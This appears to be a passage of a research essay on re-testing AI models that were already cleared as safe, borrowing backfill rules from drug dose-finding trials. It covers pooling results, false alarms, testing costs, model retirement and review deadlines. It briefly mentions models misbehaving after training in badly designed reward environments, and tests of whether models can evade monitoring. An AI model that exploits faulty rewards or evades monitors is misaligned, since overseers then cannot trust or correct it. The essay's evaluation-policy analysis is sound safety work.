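Kaplan's explanation is that more capable pretrained models generalise better from alignment training. But reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model earns rewards for doing tasks well, can make misbehaviour worse if the model is intensely optimised in an environment with a badly designed reward. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this training, and Kaplan links some recent incidents to faulty ones. One such fault could make a model behave worse than both its predecessor and its successor, which evaluators could not predict from its position on a capability scale.

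A model's overall risk depends on both its inclination to attempt harm and its ability to succeed. In an invented example, a weaker model attempts something harmful in 4 percent of situations and succeeds in 20 percent of those attempts, so its risk is 0.8 percent. A stronger model attempts harm in only 2 percent of situations but succeeds 60 percent of the time, so its risk is 1.2 percent. The weaker model would do worse in a test of behaviour but still be safer overall. If the stronger model attempted harm in only 1 percent of situations, its risk would be 0.6 percent, and it would be the safer model. A developer can tell these cases apart by testing ability and behaviour separately.

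Accuracy is not a reliable guide to safety either. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked the wrong answers that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm if a doctor acted on them. Each model answered every question under six conditions, four of which appear below.

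| What the model received | Correct answers | High-risk errors | High-risk share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question and answer options | 73.5% | 12.0% | 45% |
| Passages from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 40% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 47% |
| An explanation written by clinicians | 94.1% | 2.6% | 44% |

*Averages over 34 models. The last column is calculated from the other two.*

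The multi-step search made the models more accurate than the single search but increased high-risk errors by 0.7 percentage points. That is between one and two questions for the average model, so it would be weak evidence on its own. Dangerous errors that a model made with high confidence rose more, from 5.7 to 8.0 percent.

Wind and colleagues compared ways of using the same models, so this result is relevant to what a clearance covers but does not show that stronger models are more dangerous than weaker ones. The condition accounted for 45 percent of the variation in high-risk errors, while model family accounted for 8 percent. Part of that contrast comes from the design, since two of the six conditions gave the models text that supported the correct answer. Still, if a developer clears a model with one set of tools and customers use it with another, the original result may be little help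 in predicting how it will fail.

### Which model is the stronger one?

Drug doses can be ranked by milligrams, but AI developers have several scales for ranking models, and these can put the same two models in different orders. One such scale is pretraining loss, which Pachocki proposed as a basis for shared limits. The table compares it with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures come from Kaplan's December 2026 reply to the proposal, as reported by 机器之心 and by Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

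| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |

*Lower loss is better. The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so their losses are not comparable with each other.*

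The three Sonnet models have almost the same loss, but their index scores differ by more than 10 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the even larger gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning, which loss does not capture.

The two scales can also disagree about which model is stronger. GPT-4.5 has a better loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. Suppose GPT-4.5 passed a safety test that o3 failed. If we ranked the models by loss, o3 would be the weaker model but look more dangerous, and a trial designer's rule would treat the results as a conflict. The index ranks o3 higher, so the same results would match what most people expect. Loss and the index also rank Anthropic's internal model from August and Opus 5.5 in opposite orders, though the 1.6-point difference on the index could easily be noise.

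The relationship between the scales also changes over time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If each capability tier covered 0.02 on this scale, developers would have taken about 11 months to cross one at the earlier rate and would take less than seven weeks at the later rate. Capability indices have not sped up nearly as much. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested in December, only as a hypothesis, that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

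Loss does have advantages, however. It condenses broad ability into one number and doesn't hit a ceiling as benchmarks do. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and Pachocki hopes it can serve as a warning of abilities that nobody is testing for yet. In the passage that Davidmanheim quoted, he also wanted limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", rather than on loss alone. But a dose scale is useful because the dose predicts the effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted on Don't Worry About the Vase, objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

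Kaplan sees two drawbacks to using loss as a limit, besides the fact that it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. First, a company could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for instance by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining. To get a worse index score, it would have to offer a worse product or misreport its results, which auditors would be more likely to catch. Second, a limit on pretraining alone could push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier.

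He would therefore track loss alongside a capability index for the fully trained model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Using several measures would suit a backfill design better than any single scale, because a model can be far ahead on one measure and ordinary on another.

Anthropic's version of the index uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the organisation, few results connect these benchmarks to the public data, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Anthropic also tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in public ones, which could make OpenAI's models look weaker than they are.

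The index is probably the better choice for ranking models before a safety comparison, since the test usually examines the fully trained model. If loss and the index give opposite rankings for two models, evaluators have little basis for expecting either to be more dangerous, and they should not pool the results.

### How a trial resolves conflicting results

BF-BOIN and BE-BOIN, two of the backfill designs in the simulations above, have an explicit rule for a lower dose that looks too toxic. Both belong to the BOIN family, which *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions* (Ananthakrishnan, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes as simple to run despite its Bayesian basis. Investigators only compare the observed DLT rate with two boundaries. The trial goes up a dose if the rate is at or below the lower boundary, λₑ, goes down a dose if it is above the upper boundary, λ_d, and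 otherwise stays at the same dose.

As Wakayama and colleagues explain, the boundaries come from three hypotheses about a dose: that its true DLT rate equals the target φ, that it equals a lower rate φ₁ at which patients are clearly getting too little, or that it equals a higher rate φ₂ at which they are clearly getting too much. The lower boundary is the observed rate that φ₁ and φ explain equally well:

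λₑ = log((1 − φ₁) / (1 − φ)) / log(φ(1 − φ₁) / (φ₁(1 − φ)))

The upper boundary is the observed rate that φ and φ₂ explain equally well:

λ_d = log((1 − φ) / (1 − φ₂)) / log(φ₂(1 − φ) / (φ(1 − φ₂)))

Designers usually set φ₁ at 60 percent of the target and φ₂ at 140 percent. For a target of 25 percent, these are 15 and 35 percent, which gives boundaries of 0.197 and 0.298.

*BE-BOIN* gives an example in which the results at a lower dose support a more cautious decision than those at the current dose. None of the three patients at the current dose has had a DLT, so the trial would normally move to a higher dose. At the lower dose, none of the three original patients had a DLT, but both patients added through backfilling did. That makes 2 out of 5, or 40 percent, which is above the upper boundary.

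The rule pools the patients from the conflicting dose up to the current dose. If the two doses are adjacent, the pooled result is 2 DLTs in 8 patients, or 0.25. With a target of 25 percent, this is between the boundaries, so the trial treats more patients at the current dose before going higher.

Pooling makes sense here because the samples are small. If both doses had a true DLT rate of 25 percent, the chance of seeing no DLTs in three patients would be 42 percent, and the chance of at least two in five would be 37 percent. Neither result would be surprising, so the apparent reversal is probably noise around similar rates.

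Small changes in the data can lead to very different decisions. With a third DLT at the lower dose, the pooled rate would be 3 in 8, or 0.375, and the trial would have to move to a lower dose. Because the lower dose's own rate would be 0.6, the trial would skip it and move to the dose below it. But suppose the conflicting dose, with 2 DLTs in 5 patients, is two steps down, and none of three patients at the dose in between had a DLT. The pooled rate would then be 2 in 11, or 0.18, and the trial would move to a higher dose despite the high rate at the conflicting dose.

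When BE-BOIN pools patients still under observation, it estimates their missing results. For example, at a dose with an estimated DLT rate of 20 percent, a patient who has completed one month of a three-month observation period without a DLT counts as about a sixth of a DLT.

### When pooling would mislead an AI developer

An AI developer could reasonably use a similar rule in some cases. Suppose evaluators gave two neighbouring models the same test of a dangerous ability, with the same elicitation and only a few expensive runs each. If the weaker model scored higher, the difference would often be noise, and pooling the two models' results would be a sensible way to decide whether to pause.

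The case for pooling is much weaker with hundreds of runs. Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 10 percent, a cleared model fails 20 of 100 runs, and a stronger model fails 10 of 900. The pooled rate is 3 percent, well within the limit, because the stronger model contributed most of the runs. But the cleared model's own 95 percent interval is about 13 to 29 percent, so sampling error can't explain why it exceeded the limit.

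Pooling the results is also a problem when elicitation differs. A re-test happens later, so it will often use better tools than the stronger model's original evaluation did. Pooling would then dilute the better measurement with the worse one, and could lower the estimated risk when it should rise. Evaluators should instead give the stronger model the same tools and test it again before using either result.

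Pooling can erase a real difference in behaviour. The audit scores of the four Claude models fall at every step, so the isotonic regression that BE-BOIN uses for its final estimates would replace all four with their average, 2.94, and the trend would disappear. Haiku 5.5 would look better than it scored, and Fable 5.2 would look worse.

Even when the expected order is right, models' results may be less independent than patients' results. On each of the 15 questions that produced the most high-risk errors in Wind and colleagues' benchmark, between 53 and 97 percent of the 34 models made such an error. If several models fail the same badly worded question, pooling their results makes the estimate look more certain without making it more accurate. Testing on more questions would improve the estimate more than testing more models.

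Some failures shouldn't be averaged with other results. If a weaker model produces a working design for a dangerous weapon and experts confirm the design, the ability exists, even if a stronger model later refuses fifty times.

### Most alarms may be false

A developer who re-tests often will sometimes get an alarming result by chance. If it runs 20 independent re-tests a year, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If any alarm automatically stopped the next training run, a company with safe models would have a run stopped in about two years out of three.

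Re-tests that share software and graders are not fully independent. A year without any false alarms is therefore more likely, but a single fault can set off several at once, so matching alarms are weaker evidence than they appear.

As an invented example, suppose that 1 in 20 cleared models really is over the limit, and that a re-test detects such a model 80 percent of the time. In an average year, 20 re-tests would produce 0.8 true alarms and 0.95 false ones, so slightly more than half of the alarms would be false.

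The developer could require stronger evidence before a re-test raises an alarm. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.25 percent per re-test would cut the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 5 percent. But with the same number of runs, the chance of detecting a model over the limit would drop from 80 percent to about 37 percent.

Repeating only the re-tests that raise an alarm works better. If the developer acts only when an independent second test agrees, the false alarm rate is again 5 percent × 5 percent, or 0.25 percent, but the chance of detection is 80 percent × 80 percent, or 64 percent. About 93 percent of confirmed alarms would be real. On average, the developer would need fewer than two extra tests a year.

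Rerunning the same test would reproduce any scoring bug, so the second test should use fresh tasks and, if possible, different graders. Someone should also read the transcripts of the failures. Kaplan's proposal includes auditors who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They could run the second test, including on internal models that outsiders cannot reach.

While the check is under way, the developer can use BE-BOIN's middle option and stay at the current tier. This causes some delay, but the developer doesn't have to withdraw a model because of a result that may be wrong.

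### Reopening a clearance

Once the developer knows what caused an alarm, the choice of response becomes easier.

| What the check finds | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The failures don't recur in an independent test | Keep the clearance and record the alarm |
| The software or grading was faulty | Correct the results of every model that it affected |
| The model has a dangerous ability | Add safeguards, and re-test stronger models for the same ability |
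| The danger appears only with certain tools or access | Restrict those tools or limit who can use them |
| This model has a harmful tendency that others lack | Retrain it or withdraw it |

If the problem is a dangerous ability, withdrawing only the weaker model would make little sense. Stronger models probably have the same ability, and anyone who wanted to misuse it could switch to one of them. The result should lead the developer to reconsider every stronger model, including any still in training. If the problem is a harmful tendency, withdrawing only the weaker model may make sense, because the developer can move its users to a better-behaved successor.

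Withdrawal also works only for models that a company hosts itself, because a developer cannot take back weights that people have downloaded. This makes a danger discovered late much harder to deal with, so an open-weight model arguably needs the more demanding test before release.

Current safety frameworks appear to contain little about reopening a clearance. The Frontier Model Forum describes them as connecting capability assessments to decisions about development or deployment. If a re-test showed that a cleared model had reached a capability threshold, the developer would presumably have to add the matching safeguards. But OpenAI requires models with High capability to have safeguards before deployment, and that condition is easier to apply to a new model than to one that customers already use.

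Anthropic's Risk Reports come closer, because they cover deployed models again every three to six months, which gives the company a regular chance to change its mind. It would still need a rule for how strong the evidence must be and how quickly it should act. BOIN trials have such rules in a decision table that investigators can prepare before the first patient enrols. An AI developer could do the same before its first re-test, when it does not yet know which answer would be convenient.

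### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest recent case of a company withdrawing and restoring released models began with a government order. On June 12, 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models, according to Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that access began returning on July 1.

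No public evidence shows that a re-test prompted the order. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that the department never explained the controls and that Anthropic had not learned the reason for them. It also noted that the controls followed the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only that month, which left little time to re-test it.

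The reason for lifting the controls is almost as unclear. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that the department had reviewed national security concerns. That review may or may not have involved new tests of the models.

The case shows that a company can switch off a hosted model and bring it back within three weeks, so withdrawal is a practical option. But without a published reason, other developers could not check whether their own models had the same problem, if there was one.

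## What does re-testing cost, and does it delay the review?

Running an existing automated test on one more model usually costs between a few dollars and about $10,000, which is very little for a company that trains frontier models. Building a new test or running a study with human participants can cost millions. Re-testing an old model delays the decision about a new one only if that decision has to wait for the result or the same few experts have to do both jobs.

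### The price of one more run

Model usage can be cheap. *CFAgentBench* (2026) gives agents 40 construction-finance tasks and five attempts at each. A full pass takes about 9.9 million input tokens and 0.3 million output tokens, and costs $0.78 to $2.98 for an open-weight model. At Anthropic's list prices, it would cost about $12 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $57 for Claude Opus 4.8.

About 97 percent of the tokens are input, because the software resends the whole history to the model at every step. If every step adds the same amount of text, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the input. Tests of long, difficult tasks therefore cost far more, although providers charge less for text they have recently processed.

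| Test | What the model does | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| CFAgentBench | Construction finance, five attempts per task | $0.78–$57 |
| GAIA | General assistant tasks | $7.80–$2,829 |
| RE-Bench | AI research engineering | $140–$840, computing only |
| BABA-Bench | Acting on behalf of patients, three attempts per case | about $770 for Claude Opus 5 |
| MLE-Bench | Machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
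| PaperBench | Replicating research papers | about $9,500 |

*The BABA-Bench figure comes from *BABA-Bench* (2026). Those for GAIA, RE-Bench, MLE-Bench and PaperBench come from Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).*

Repeated runs multiply these prices. Hugging Face reports that running nine models on nine agent benchmarks once cost about $40,000, or roughly $4,400 per model. Running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. A developer could re-test five cleared models eight times each for about $178,000, which is less than half a percent of the $50 million to $100 million that the article gives as the cost of training a frontier model.

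Outside evaluators have much smaller budgets. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which produced those 81 sets of results, did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on a benchmark of web tasks because it would have cost about $20,000.

Re-tests with better elicitation are the most likely to change an old result, but they also cost more than simple reruns. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, a software engineering benchmark, cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. A team improving its prompts and tools repeats the test after each change, so two dozen attempts at that price would cost over $50,000. Anthropic's attack on HAWK cost about $100,000.

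But spending more doesn't guarantee a better test. On the same web benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and completed 40 percent of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42 percent.

### Graders and shorter tests

Grading a test can cost more than running the model on it. PaperBench has 8,316 grading criteria across its 20 papers. An inexpensive AI judge costs about $66 per paper, or $1,320 in total. Using OpenAI's o1 as the judge would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in total, which is about twice the cost of having the tested model attempt the papers.

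Developers don't seem to publish what they pay human graders, so the figures in this example are invented. If experts paid $150 an hour spend 20 minutes on each of 500 transcripts, grading takes about 167 hours and costs $25,000. A re-test that needs expert grading is therefore expensive even if running the model costs almost nothing.

Regrading saved transcripts avoids the cost of running the model again. For PaperBench with the cheap judge, regrading would cost $1,320 instead of $9,500. Hugging Face argues that evaluators waste money by publishing only a final score, because the next team then has to pay for the same runs again.

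Shorter tests save money too. Researchers have shortened some question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while still ranking models in nearly the same order. Agent benchmarks have proved harder to shrink. Keeping only the tasks that past models completed 30 to 70 percent of the time reduced them by a factor of 2 to 3.5. These tasks are informative for the same reason as the runs near the risk limit in the four-tier example.

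But clearance depends on whether a model's failure rate is below a limit, so a short test that only ranks models correctly is not enough. A developer would need to check the short test against the full one before relying on it.

*EarlyEval* predicts from the first part of an agent's run whether the agent will succeed. This could work well for ordinary software tasks, but in tests of dangerous abilities it risks missing successes that come late in a run, such as Mythos Preview's attack on AES.

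Checkpoints require no additional training, but testing many of them can be expensive. Pythia's developers released 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models, or 2,464 in all. Perlitz and colleagues, quoted by Hugging Face, noted that evaluating checkpoints may cost more than pretraining. Pythia's models were small, so this would not hold for a frontier model, but the expense is still a good reason to test only a handful of checkpoints.

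### Fixed costs and added costs

Building a test costs far more than most single runs. METR (2026) gives a cost of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, which tests practical biology research skills, and an estimated $0.4 million for VCT, a virology test. A developer usually builds or buys a new test for its newest model, so running the test on older models adds only the cost of usage, grading and some staff time. If the developer builds a test just to re-examine old models, the benefits of backfilling have to justify the whole cost.

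Human uplift studies have a different cost structure. In one study that METR describes, Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet. They spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks similar to the steps for reconstructing a virus. AI helped with some steps but had no significant effect on success across the three core tasks combined. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work.

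METR writes that most of this cost is fixed, and that adding another model is "straightforward" once participants have been recruited. This saving applies only while the trial is running. A benchmark can be rerun later, but a developer who wants to run a human trial on a cleared model a year later has to recruit new people, even if it can reuse the tasks and procedures, because the original participants have left and are no longer novices after eight weeks in a laboratory.

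Including the cleared model in the next trial as an additional group would usually be cheaper, but spreading the same participants over more groups makes each comparison less precise. For example, in a trial with 150 people and a 30 percent success rate in every group, the standard error of the difference between any two groups is 7.5 percentage points with two groups of 75, and 9.2 with three groups of 50.

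Keeping the original precision would take another 75 people, or roughly $930,000 at Active Site's average of about $12,400 per participant. The real cost should be much lower because that average includes fixed costs. METR also raises the possibility of a continuous trial that recruits as new models appear, which would make it easier to add an older model at any time.

The Frontier Model Forum considers such studies extremely resource-intensive and possibly not feasible for every model, so it suggests running them periodically and applying the results to representative models. But *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cautions that results from one model version may not transfer to another. Including an old model alongside a new one would help test whether they do, which would be especially useful for predicting uplift from benchmark scores.

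### Old models can be hard to reach

Older models can cost more to run than newer ones. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, while *TraceBench* (2026) lists the newer Opus 4.6 at $5 and $25. If both used the same number of tokens, a pass through CFAgentBench would cost about $171 with Opus 4.1 and $57 with Opus 4.6. These are customer prices, and a developer running its own models pays only for the computing.

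Outsiders may be unable to run an old model at any price once its developer retires it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Opus 4.1 as retired on August 5, 2026, and Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. Opus 4.5 is due to follow on January 22, 2027. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-5 and o3 to shut down on December 11, 2026. By late January, at least four of the six models in the earlier comparison of METR's old and new time horizons will be unavailable through their developers' standard interfaces. Some Claude models may stay available longer on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, which set their own retirement dates.

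Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and OpenAI normally gives at least six months for generally available ones. Sixty days is plenty of time to run an automated benchmark. An eight-week human trial would finish within 60 days only if it began within four days of the announcement, with participants already recruited.

Interfaces and testing tools also change. In October 2026, Anthropic released a version of its interface that returns an error if a request includes the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's output is. An evaluator repeating an old test exactly would need an earlier version that still accepts the setting. OpenAI set November 30 as the closing date for its evaluation tool and told users to move to another one. Such changes can affect scores, as METR found when it switched testing software.

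OpenAI is also ending self-serve fine-tuning. From January 6, 2027, even existing customers will not be able to start new fine-tuning jobs. Outside evaluators will lose one way to test what a determined user could get an old model to do. But this kind of re-test will matter less for OpenAI's closed models, because malicious customers will not be able to fine-tune them that way either.

Developers can avoid most of these problems internally by keeping the weights. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, from November 2025, commits the company to preserving the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as it exists. The commitment also covers models in significant internal use from that point on. Anthropic called this a low-cost step. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that it went beyond anything he had seen at other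 labs.

The commitment doesn't cover the scaffolds, test environments and settings that a re-test also needs. It may also leave out special versions of a model. The Forum describes versions with reduced safety restrictions that developers keep only for assessments, because refusals can hide what a model can do. Evaluators would need such a version most for a re-test, but it may not count as in significant internal use if nobody outside the evaluation team uses it.

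Keeping a model available to the public costs more than storing it. Anthropic says the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use the model, and others can request access through the API. Anthropic has not promised to do this for other models. OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model is shut down.

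量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that supporters of GPT-4o, which left ChatGPT in February 2026, were still campaigning to save it in October. One proposed that OpenAI adopt an archive policy and publish the retired model's weights. Anyone with enough computing power could then re-test the model, but OpenAI could no longer withdraw it if a re-test found something dangerous. A developer could get most of the safety benefit by giving selected evaluators private access to retired models.

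### When the decision has to wait

Suppose a developer needs 30 days to review a new model and also wants to re-test a cleared one, which takes 10 days. The decision date depends on who does the re-test and when it starts.

| How the re-test happens | When the developer can decide |
|---|---|
| A separate team finishes it before the review begins | Day 30 |
| A separate team starts it on the first day of the review | Day 30 |
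| Software runs it, but the review team needs three days to check the results | Day 33 |
| A separate team starts it after day 25, and the decision depends on it | Day 35 |
| The only qualified team does it as well as the review | Day 40 |

*Invented numbers.*

If a separate team runs the re-test, the decision comes after max(30, s + 10) days, where s is the number of days before the re-test starts. The re-test therefore adds no delay if it starts within 20 days. A single team needs 30 + 10 = 40 days, however the work is scheduled. Hiring or training a second team could therefore reduce delay more than making the test faster.

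An early start also leaves time to check an alarm. If the first re-test raises an alarm on day 10, the developer can run a second, independent test and still decide on day 30. If the alarm comes on day 29, the developer has to postpone the decision or make it without knowing whether the alarm is real.

Barnett and colleagues found time savings in simulated drug trials, but they assumed that backfill patients were available immediately. An AI developer can start a preserved model at any time, but people who can interpret the results may not be as readily available. Re-testing won't make a review shorter than 30 days unless it replaces some of the new model's tests.

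The decision to clear a new model should sometimes wait for a re-test. If a developer plans to clear the model because it resembles an older one, and has just found a serious flaw in the older model's evaluation, the comparison is worth little until the older model has been re-tested. The decision doesn't need to wait for a routine re-test of a model three generations back, because hardly any plausible result would change it.

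The Forum's estimates suggest that most re-tests could fit inside a review. It reports that developers can complete mostly automated comparisons within days, and that tests for particular obstacles to serious harm take a few days to a couple of weeks. It also suggests treating results as valid for a limited time and setting a date to reassess them. Re-tests on a fixed schedule would often finish before the next model was ready.

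A human trial can't fit within a 30-day review. Even if participants and tasks were ready on the first day, an eight-week trial would delay the end of the review to day 56. Developers launched four new frontier models during Active Site's trial. METR therefore proposes running such trials separately from releases, perhaps twice a year, and using them to check the faster benchmarks.

### How much time reviewers get

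In the United States, a June 2026 executive order created a voluntary 30-day window in which the government can examine powerful AI models before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that the order doesn't give the government authority to approve or block a launch, so a developer would not have to delay a release for an unfinished test. In August, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the framework's details were complete, but the government still hadn't published them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether the framework allows re-tests of older models.

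The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a similar period. Under the code, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most model evaluations, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Unlike the American window, which is a maximum, this period is a minimum for companies that have signed the code.

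Actual evaluations have often been much shorter. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a week with Claude Sonnet 4. They found no frontier company that appeared to have given external evaluators more than 20 business days.

With a deadline this short, re-testing an old model takes time away from testing the new one, even if it doesn't delay the review. If evaluators have five working days and spend two on an old model, the new model loses 40 percent of its testing time. That would usually be a bad trade, because evaluators learn far more from extra runs on a new model near the limit than from extra runs on an older one, as in the four-tier example.

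Evaluators have good reason to complain about these deadlines. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build suitable scaffolds or repeat failed tests. They can find obvious problems, but their elicitation may be shallow. Re-tests have been best at exposing these weaknesses, so developers have more reason to re-test a model that was cleared in a rush.

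After release, the evaluators have more time, and the model they are testing is less likely to change. But the public version may be a poor substitute for pre-release access, because its safeguards can hide dangerous abilities and its rate limits can keep evaluators from running enough tests. A developer could fix this by letting evaluators keep that access for another month or two, which would take only some staff time and continued security precautions and wouldn't delay the launch.

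Developers have reasonable objections to a longer wait before release. Their staff have to supervise outside testers, and a model may change so much in 20 business days that the testers' results no longer apply to the released version. A delay also keeps a useful product from customers, possibly while a competitor launches its own. The Forum describes a compromise in which developers give trusted partners limited access while testing continues, if early results suggest little risk.

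This argument for speed is convincing for routine re-tests of old models, which seldom need to delay a new one. It is a weaker reason to give evaluators of the new model only a week, since they may need more time to find a serious problem at all. METR's proposal for testing between releases also assumes that the developer can strengthen a model's safeguards afterwards and that the risk in the meantime is tolerable, but neither assumption is safe for a model with downloadable weights.

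## How many re-tests are worth buying?

A sensible default is to re-test the highest cleared tier with one batch of runs before each scaling decision, and to re-test more widely whenever better tools, a new test or an incident casts doubt on the old results. This combination cost the least in most versions of a worked case with invented costs. Re-testing is not worth buying when a wrong decision would cost little.

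### When information is worth its price

Health economists have a standard method for deciding whether to collect more data. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) starts from the principle that information has value only if it changes a decision. The expected value of sample information is how much a study would improve the outcome, averaged over all its possible results. The study is worth doing if that value exceeds the cost of doing it.

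Their example is a policy to halve fine-particle pollution from transport, which a government will adopt only if it expects the policy to prevent at least 500 strokes a year. The estimate is 375, with a plausible range of roughly 120 to 800. Learning every unknown would be worth as much as preventing 31 strokes. Learning only the background level of pollution would be worth less than one, even though that level could be anywhere from 10 to 30 micrograms per cubic metre, because hardly any value in that range would change the decision. Re-testing a very weak AI model can be worthless for the same reason, however uncertain its score.

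The principle also applies to AI systems already in use. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) shows that if a company cannot change its repairs in response to an evaluation, the evaluation is worth nothing and the company loses what it paid.

For a re-test, the rule is:

gain in the chance of a correct decision × loss from a wrong decision > testing cost + delay cost

Delay is on the right-hand side because waiting has a downside even when the data are free. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence*, an economic analysis of a bladder test, subtracts the costs of both further research and postponing a recommendation until that research is done.

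A developer can make two kinds of wrong decision, and they rarely cost the same. Clearing a dangerous tier may lead to harm, or at least to an expensive model that nobody can use. Holding back a safe tier costs revenue and delays whatever good the model would have done. It is better to count them separately:

(fall in the chance of clearing a dangerous tier × its loss) + (fall in the chance of holding back a safe tier × its loss) > testing cost + delay cost

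Either fall can be negative, meaning an increase. If extra data make the developer more cautious, as in some of the drug trials, the developer will hold back more safe tiers.

### Break-even points from the drug trials

In the one-cycle simulations by Barnett and colleagues, backfilling added 12 patients and raised the chance of finding the MTD by 4 percentage points. That gain offsets the extra patients only if a wrong choice is at least 300 times as bad as adding one patient (12 / 0.04). *BE-BOIN* reports an average gain of 2.7 points for 9.7 extra patients, which raises that ratio to about 360.

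Neither figure includes the time saved. Barnett and colleagues' trials were six weeks shorter, so if the sponsor values each week as much as one added patient, the break-even point halves to 150. If a week is worth two patients, the time saved offsets all 12 added patients, and the improvement in accuracy is a net gain.

Counting the two kinds of mistake separately, instead of using a single accuracy figure, can also change whether backfilling is worthwhile. In Celum and Bagley's smallest trials, backfilling added about 11 patients and the correct selection rate was slightly lower, so it could never be worthwhile if all mistakes were equally bad. But the share of trials that chose too high a combination fell by 6.9 points, while the share that erred on the low side rose by about 7.2. Suppose choosing too low is as bad as enrolling 100 extra patients. Backfilling then breaks even if choosing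 too high is as bad as enrolling about 260, which is easy to believe for a drug with deadly side effects.

None of these ratios applies directly to evaluation runs. If a run costs $50, a ratio of 300 would make re-testing worthwhile whenever a wrong decision costs more than $15,000, which would justify almost any re-test. The trials gained 4 points because many doses went from three patients to nine. A developer that already has 100 runs at each tier gains far less from 12 more. In the four-tier example, adding them at tier 3 reduces the standard error of the limit by only 4 percent. Evaluation also differs from the trials because the runs share one set of weights and the developer has to predict the risk of a tier it hasn't tested.

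### Each extra batch adds less

The four-tier example shows how quickly the benefit falls before tier 4 exists, starting from 100 runs at each of the first three tiers.

| Extra runs at tier 3 | Standard error of the limit, in tiers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.551 |
| 100 | 0.439 |
| 200 | 0.393 |
| 400 | 0.351 |
| Unlimited | 0.274 |

*Invented numbers, from the variance formula given earlier.*

The first 100 runs reduce the standard error by 0.112 tiers, the next 100 by 0.046, and the 200 after that by about 0.021 per hundred. The standard error cannot fall below 0.274, because even unlimited runs at tier 3 would determine only one point on the curve. Estimating the slope still depends on comparing tier 3 with tiers 1 and 2, which have no new data.

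Even these modest gains depend on every run being independent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the usual correction for clustered runs, such as several attempts at the same task. The effective number of runs is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of runs, m is the number of attempts per task, and ρ measures how similar those attempts are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

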